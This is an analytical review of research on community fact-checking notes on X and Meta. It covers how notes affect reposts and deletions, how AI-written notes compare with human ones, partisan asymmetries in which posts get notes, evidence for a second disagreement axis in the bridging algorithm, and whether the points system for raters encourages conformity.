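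A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a misleading post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and the note appears after 800 of them. If the note halves the remaining 200, the post ends up with 900, a cut of 10%. If the note had appeared after 500, the cut would have been 25%. If 15% of misleading posts get a note, each of these loses 10% of its reposts, and all misleading posts are equally popular, total reposts of misleading posts fall by only 1.5%. A comparison of totals before and after the roll-out could easily miss a change that small.

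The measured effects are somewhat larger than the 10% in this example, partly because notes tend to arrive sooner on posts that many people see. Renault and colleagues also criticise the roll-out study for using each post's final repost count, which combines reposts from before and after the note.

Deletions add to the effect. Users deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes had scored just above the threshold and 8.6% of those just below it. The later University of Giessen study, *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, found that a note raised the likelihood of deletion by 94.3%. A deleted post stops spreading, and Renault and colleagues could not follow the reposts of deleted posts, so they think their estimate is probably too low.

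Notes slow the spread of political posts and posts by prominent accounts less than that of other posts. These posts are also less likely to get a note and more likely to lose it. The averages therefore overstate how well the system works on the posts that worry its critics most.

### AI note writers

AI writers might help if much of the delay comes before anyone has written a note and many false posts never get one. The R Street Institute studied their first seven months, September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. The algorithm published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, so AI accounts wrote about one in seven of the published notes.

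Among notes that got a verdict of either kind, 88.8% of AI notes ended as "Helpful", compared with 68.5% of human notes. Each published AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for a human one, so AI notes use far less of contributors' time. But AI and human writers choose their own posts. The AI writers may have picked easier cases, and raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. A fair test would have both write about the same posts.

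Notes written by AI still have to wait for raters. Their median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be chance. About 80% of AI notes got no verdict. R Street suggests steering raters towards notes by writers with good records, which it thinks could nearly double the number of notes that reach users. That would help notes that few people have looked at more than notes on which raters are split.

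### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would drop its American fact-checkers, and its own notes began to appear that April. By September 2026 Meta was reporting 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July.

These numbers are large for a young programme, but they mostly measure its activity, not the share of false posts that get notes. Someone who saw one note in July counts towards the 200 million, no matter how many false posts they saw without one. Outsiders can calculate X's publication rate because X releases its notes and ratings. For Meta, the publication Indicator measured coverage more directly, by starting with false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. It found notes on only 3% of them. These posts are not a random sample, but they are the kind that Meta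 used to pay fact-checkers to find.

The midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed Meta's notes from the campaign in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, an article for Indicator. Contributors corrected politicians, but some of their notes were not fact-checks, and Mantzarlis concludes that amateurs behave differently from professionals. A count of Meta's notes may therefore overstate how much fact-checking the notes have replaced.

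The Oversight Board, which Meta funds, has said that Community Notes is not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times. In September 2026 Meta said it had begun testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but it did not say when they might replace the fact-checkers there. AFP, which reported both developments, has a stake in the outcome because it is one of Meta's fact-checkers in the region.

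## Partisan effects and the single axis of disagreement

Community Notes contributors take political sides, as Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's fact-checkers did. A bridging algorithm can correct for this only if it has identified the disagreement that divides them.

### Contributors mostly correct their opponents

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022) that contributors to the pilot tended to judge political opponents' posts negatively and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. According to the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, partisanship often predicted these judgements better than the content did.

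A correction made for partisan reasons can still be right. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged tweets, and 86% were rated misleading by at least one of them, MIT Sloan reports. The sample is small and "at least one" is a lenient standard, but the contributors were clearly not flagging at random. Martel (2024) warns that partisans may still report whatever the other side posts, accurate or not. But in later work by Martel and colleagues, summarised by Mohammadi and colleagues, strongly political people flagged twice as many posts as less political people with no notable loss of quality, and a system that depends on volunteers may need that extra activity.

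In the June 2026 data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes still fell on their writer's own side of the main axis, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The most active 1% of raters supplied 23.1% of all ratings and the top 10% supplied 61.5%, so the disagreement that the algorithm learns is largely that of the most active raters.

### Why Republicans' posts get more notes

Early in the programme, most notes were on posts by people who seemed to lean liberal, but that later reversed. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 19,569 published notes, of which 69.79% were on posts by Republicans and 30.21% on posts by Democrats. The notes were in English, on posts from January 2023 to June 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

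The ratio is the product of two smaller ratios, each about 1.5. Contributors proposed one and a half times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats' (60.05% against 39.95%), and the algorithm was one and a half times as likely to publish them (10.41% against 6.78%). The gap in publication barely changed when the researchers controlled for the post's topic and for the account's followers, activity and verification. Republicans were also not more numerous on X, judging by a random sample of 474,394 posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap in their American data. Among posts with at least one proposed note, 12.9% of those by right-leaning accounts had a published note, against 8.3% of those by left-leaning accounts.

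Biased rating is an obvious possible cause of the imbalance. Renault, Mosleh and Rand rule it out in their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025), because publication requires agreement across a diverse community. That is a good answer to the charge that Democrats voted the notes through, but about half of the imbalance arises when contributors propose notes, which requires nobody's agreement. One camp could also tilt the result by blocking notes against its own side more often than the other camp does. Simulations suggest that the algorithm is highly sensitive to biased raters, and that even a few can keep helpful notes from appearing.

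Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no sign of such one-sided blocking. Notes that left-leaning raters favour, which mostly concern posts by right-leaning accounts, were published at about the same rate as notes that right-leaning raters favour. This makes the gap between 10.41% and 6.78% puzzling, but deleted posts may partly explain it. Researchers can identify a post's author only while the post is online, so if left-leaning authors more often delete posts after a note appears, the data would understate how often they are corrected.

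In theory, deletion could explain the whole gap that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti observed. A true rate of 13% on both sides would produce that gap if left-leaning authors deleted 48.5% of their corrected posts and right-leaning authors deleted 16%. To estimate actual deletion rates, the researchers inferred each post author's politics from the note's side of the axis, since X still releases notes on posts that are gone. By this measure, left-leaning authors deleted 45.2% of their corrected posts and right-leaning authors deleted 35.9%. After adjusting for these deletions, the researchers estimated true rates of 11.8% for the left and 15.6% for the right. The right's estimated rate is about a third higher than the left's, compared with more than half higher in the raw data.

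The same deletion rates would lower Renault, Mosleh and Rand's ratio from 2.3 to about 2.0. For deletion to explain the whole difference, left-leaning authors would have had to delete about 72% of their corrected posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti caution that very political accounts on the left may delete more than 45.2%. The stand-in is also rough, because published notes tend to lie near the middle of the axis, where the side is least informative about the author. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that public data can't determine the size of the difference, and suggest collecting posts before their notes are published.

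Other research supports the remaining explanation, that Republicans share more misleading material. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) cites several analyses in which American conservatives were more likely than people on the left to encounter and share untrustworthy information. It found only a small gap between mainstream-right and left politicians in Germany and Britain. *Partisan Asymmetries in Exposure to Misinformation* (2022) also found that users who shared more conservative sites shared more misinformation, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and more extreme liberals were also prone to sharing it.

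Such research usually relies on experts to judge which sources or claims are unreliable, and Republicans often distrust those experts. Mosleh pointed out in a statement from Wolfson College, Oxford, that Community Notes provides evidence that doesn't depend on experts. The main cause is therefore most likely a real difference in what people post. Still, the ratio of 2.3 doesn't measure how many more misleading posts Republicans write, because contributors choose which posts to annotate.

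### The case for one axis

Wojcik and colleagues left out a second factor in 2022 because it cut the prediction error by only about 4% and they feared overfitting. A second factor would have meant fitting one more number for every rater and every note, and with a median of ten ratings per note, those numbers could have reflected noise in the data. In its documentation, X still gives overfitting as the reason for using one factor and still expects to add more as the data grow.

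The best defence of the single axis is that it captures the main political divide even though the algorithm uses no political information. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this in 13 countries. They couldn't look up contributors' politics, because X doesn't link contributors to their public accounts, so they studied people whose posts had received notes. They placed these people on a political scale according to which members of parliament they followed, then checked whether their positions predicted which side of X's axis the notes fell on.

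They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the political scale correctly orders two randomly chosen accounts, one whose notes mostly fall on the positive side of the axis and one whose notes mostly fall on the negative side. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect scale would give 1. The AUC averaged 0.808 across the 13 countries and was lowest in Israel, at 0.729. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the axis, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats fell on the other.

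Whether the main divide is left against right depends on the country. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti single out Japan and Brazil as countries where X's axis also reflects attitudes to elites and institutions, but their figures show this most clearly for Argentina. There, an account's attitude to elites predicts the side of its notes far better (0.860) than its left-right position does (0.682). In France, left-right position is the better predictor (0.787, compared with 0.589 for attitude to elites).

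These results show that the axis captures the largest disagreement in each country. Because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted only one factor, as X does, the results don't establish that the axis captures every disagreement that matters.

### Evidence for a second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the same model with more factors. Their main fit used the 212.9 million ratings from June 2026, but X replaced that data with a smaller release before they finished comparing models, so they ran the full comparison on 55.7 million ratings from July. They hid 2% of these ratings and measured how well each model predicted them.

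| Number of axes | Error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 |
| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second axis cuts the error by 6%, about a quarter of the reduction from the first, and a third barely reduces it further. On the June ratings, adding a second axis reduced the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784. These percentage gains are not much larger than the 4% that Wojcik and colleagues dismissed in 2022, but they are now based on tens of millions of ratings, and the second axis helped in every random split that Andreou and Sirivianos tried.

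They also checked whether the model would find a second axis in data that had none. They kept the record of who had rated which note but shuffled the ratings, so that the ratings no longer reflected anyone's viewpoint. The two axes still split the variation between notes evenly, so a large share for the second axis isn't evidence that the axis is real. But the axes improved the model's predictions only on the real data.

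An axis could improve predictions just by sorting notes by subject. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes about COVID and Ukraine and estimated each rater's position on two axes from ratings on eight other topics. Holding those positions fixed, they used half of the ratings on COVID and Ukraine to place the notes and predicted the other half. For COVID, the prediction error was 0.3835 with no axis, 0.3348 with one and 0.2705 with two. For Ukraine, it was 0.3831, 0.3517 and 0.2822. On both subjects the second axis reduced the error more than the first, and its benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the raters' positions on it. How people rate notes on guns, climate or elections therefore helps predict how they rate notes on vaccines, beyond what left and right can explain.

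Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions. Notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, and both subjects divide people who accept official or scientific accounts from people who doubt them. This interpretation is plausible and fits the finding about attitudes to elites, but the researchers did not measure anyone's trust directly. The second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test also matched the main fit's first and second axes equally weakly, so the test shows that a second viewpoint exists but not that it is trust. Region or language may account for part of the second axis.

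### What the single axis misses

Andreou and Sirivianos examined what happens to notes that divide people only on the second axis. They took the fifth of notes that least divided left from right, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by distance from the middle of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Published notes attract more ratings, so the 100-rating minimum raised both figures. Without it, they were 45.8% and 2.7%.

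Adding a second axis would not by itself get these notes published, because X decides by the note intercept, which is low for these notes whether the model has one axis or two. Some of them may just be less helpful. A two-axis model does capture the support they get from people at one end of the second axis, which a one-axis model records only as weak appeal. X would need a new publication rule to use that information.

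The missing axis also cannot account for every subject on which notes fail. X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of those about immigration. (The first figure is lower than the 39% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for American scam notes, probably because it covers all countries and includes any note with words such as "fake" or "hoax".) Immigration divides raters more sharply on the first axis than any other topic and hardly at all on the second, so the current model describes that disagreement well, and few notes on immigration are published because the algorithm is working as intended. Notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza, by contrast, divide raters about as much on the second axis as on the first.

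With two axes, X would have to decide which kind of agreement to require. Suppose that, out of 100 notes, 20 win approval across both divides, 15 only across the political one and 10 only across the divide over institutions. X would publish 35 notes if it considered only the political divide, 20 if it required agreement across both divides, and 45 if it required agreement across either. The order would be the same with other numbers, because every note that bridges both divides also bridges each of them. X's present rule is less clear-cut than the politics-only rule in this example, since a split over institutions already lowers a note's intercept.

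Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether a note should need agreement across party lines, across levels of trust in institutions, or both. A rule that accepted either would publish a vaccine note that both parties endorse but people who distrust health agencies reject. It would also publish a note that only one party endorses, if its supporters differ in how much they trust institutions. Published notes would then not always have the cross-party approval on which the designers base their case. A rule that required both would give people who distrust institutions more power to block notes, and would worsen the shortage of notes that critics complain about.

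### Whether the points system makes raters conform

More axes would not help if raters hid their disagreement. In September 2022 Twitter introduced its points system for raters, called Rating Impact. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that it rewards people for guessing the outcome. They model a rating as a compromise:

reported rating = ρ × private judgement + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

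Here ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely contributors follow their own judgement. A contributor who privately rates a note 0, expects the outcome to be 1 and has a ρ of 0.6 will report 0.4. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that ρ is lower on controversial notes. They prove that, under this assumption, the algorithm misjudges the helpfulness of some notes and places some moderate members of the minority on the majority's side.

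The data fit this account. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.792 to 0.525. Relative to other raters, people in the minority also gave 7.5 percentage points less of their ratings to controversial notes.

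Other changes could have produced the same pattern. Twitter opened notes to all American users that October and relaxed the standard for a helpful note at around the same time, and no group of contributors stayed under the old rules for comparison. Bertani and colleagues found that the camps had already been growing less distinct since the switch to bridging in March. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether raters who move towards the centre are hiding their views or have started to judge notes on their merits.

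Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by reliability instead of agreement, without anyone having to decide which raters were right. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings are from its predictions, and then fits the model again with more weight on people whose ratings are closer. If one rater's average squared error is 0.05 and another's is 0.20, the first rater's ratings count four times as much. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps their influence because the model's predictions already account for that disagreement.

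On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method predicted the following week's ratings better than the standard model did. The mean error was 5.73% lower and the median error 27.99% lower, so typical predictions improved much more than the large misses did. But the method would also give a large weight to someone who always votes the party line, because that person is easy to predict even if they don't rate carefully. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights give the most precise estimate of a note's helpfulness if people rate honestly, but they leave open whether the new rule would make people more honest.
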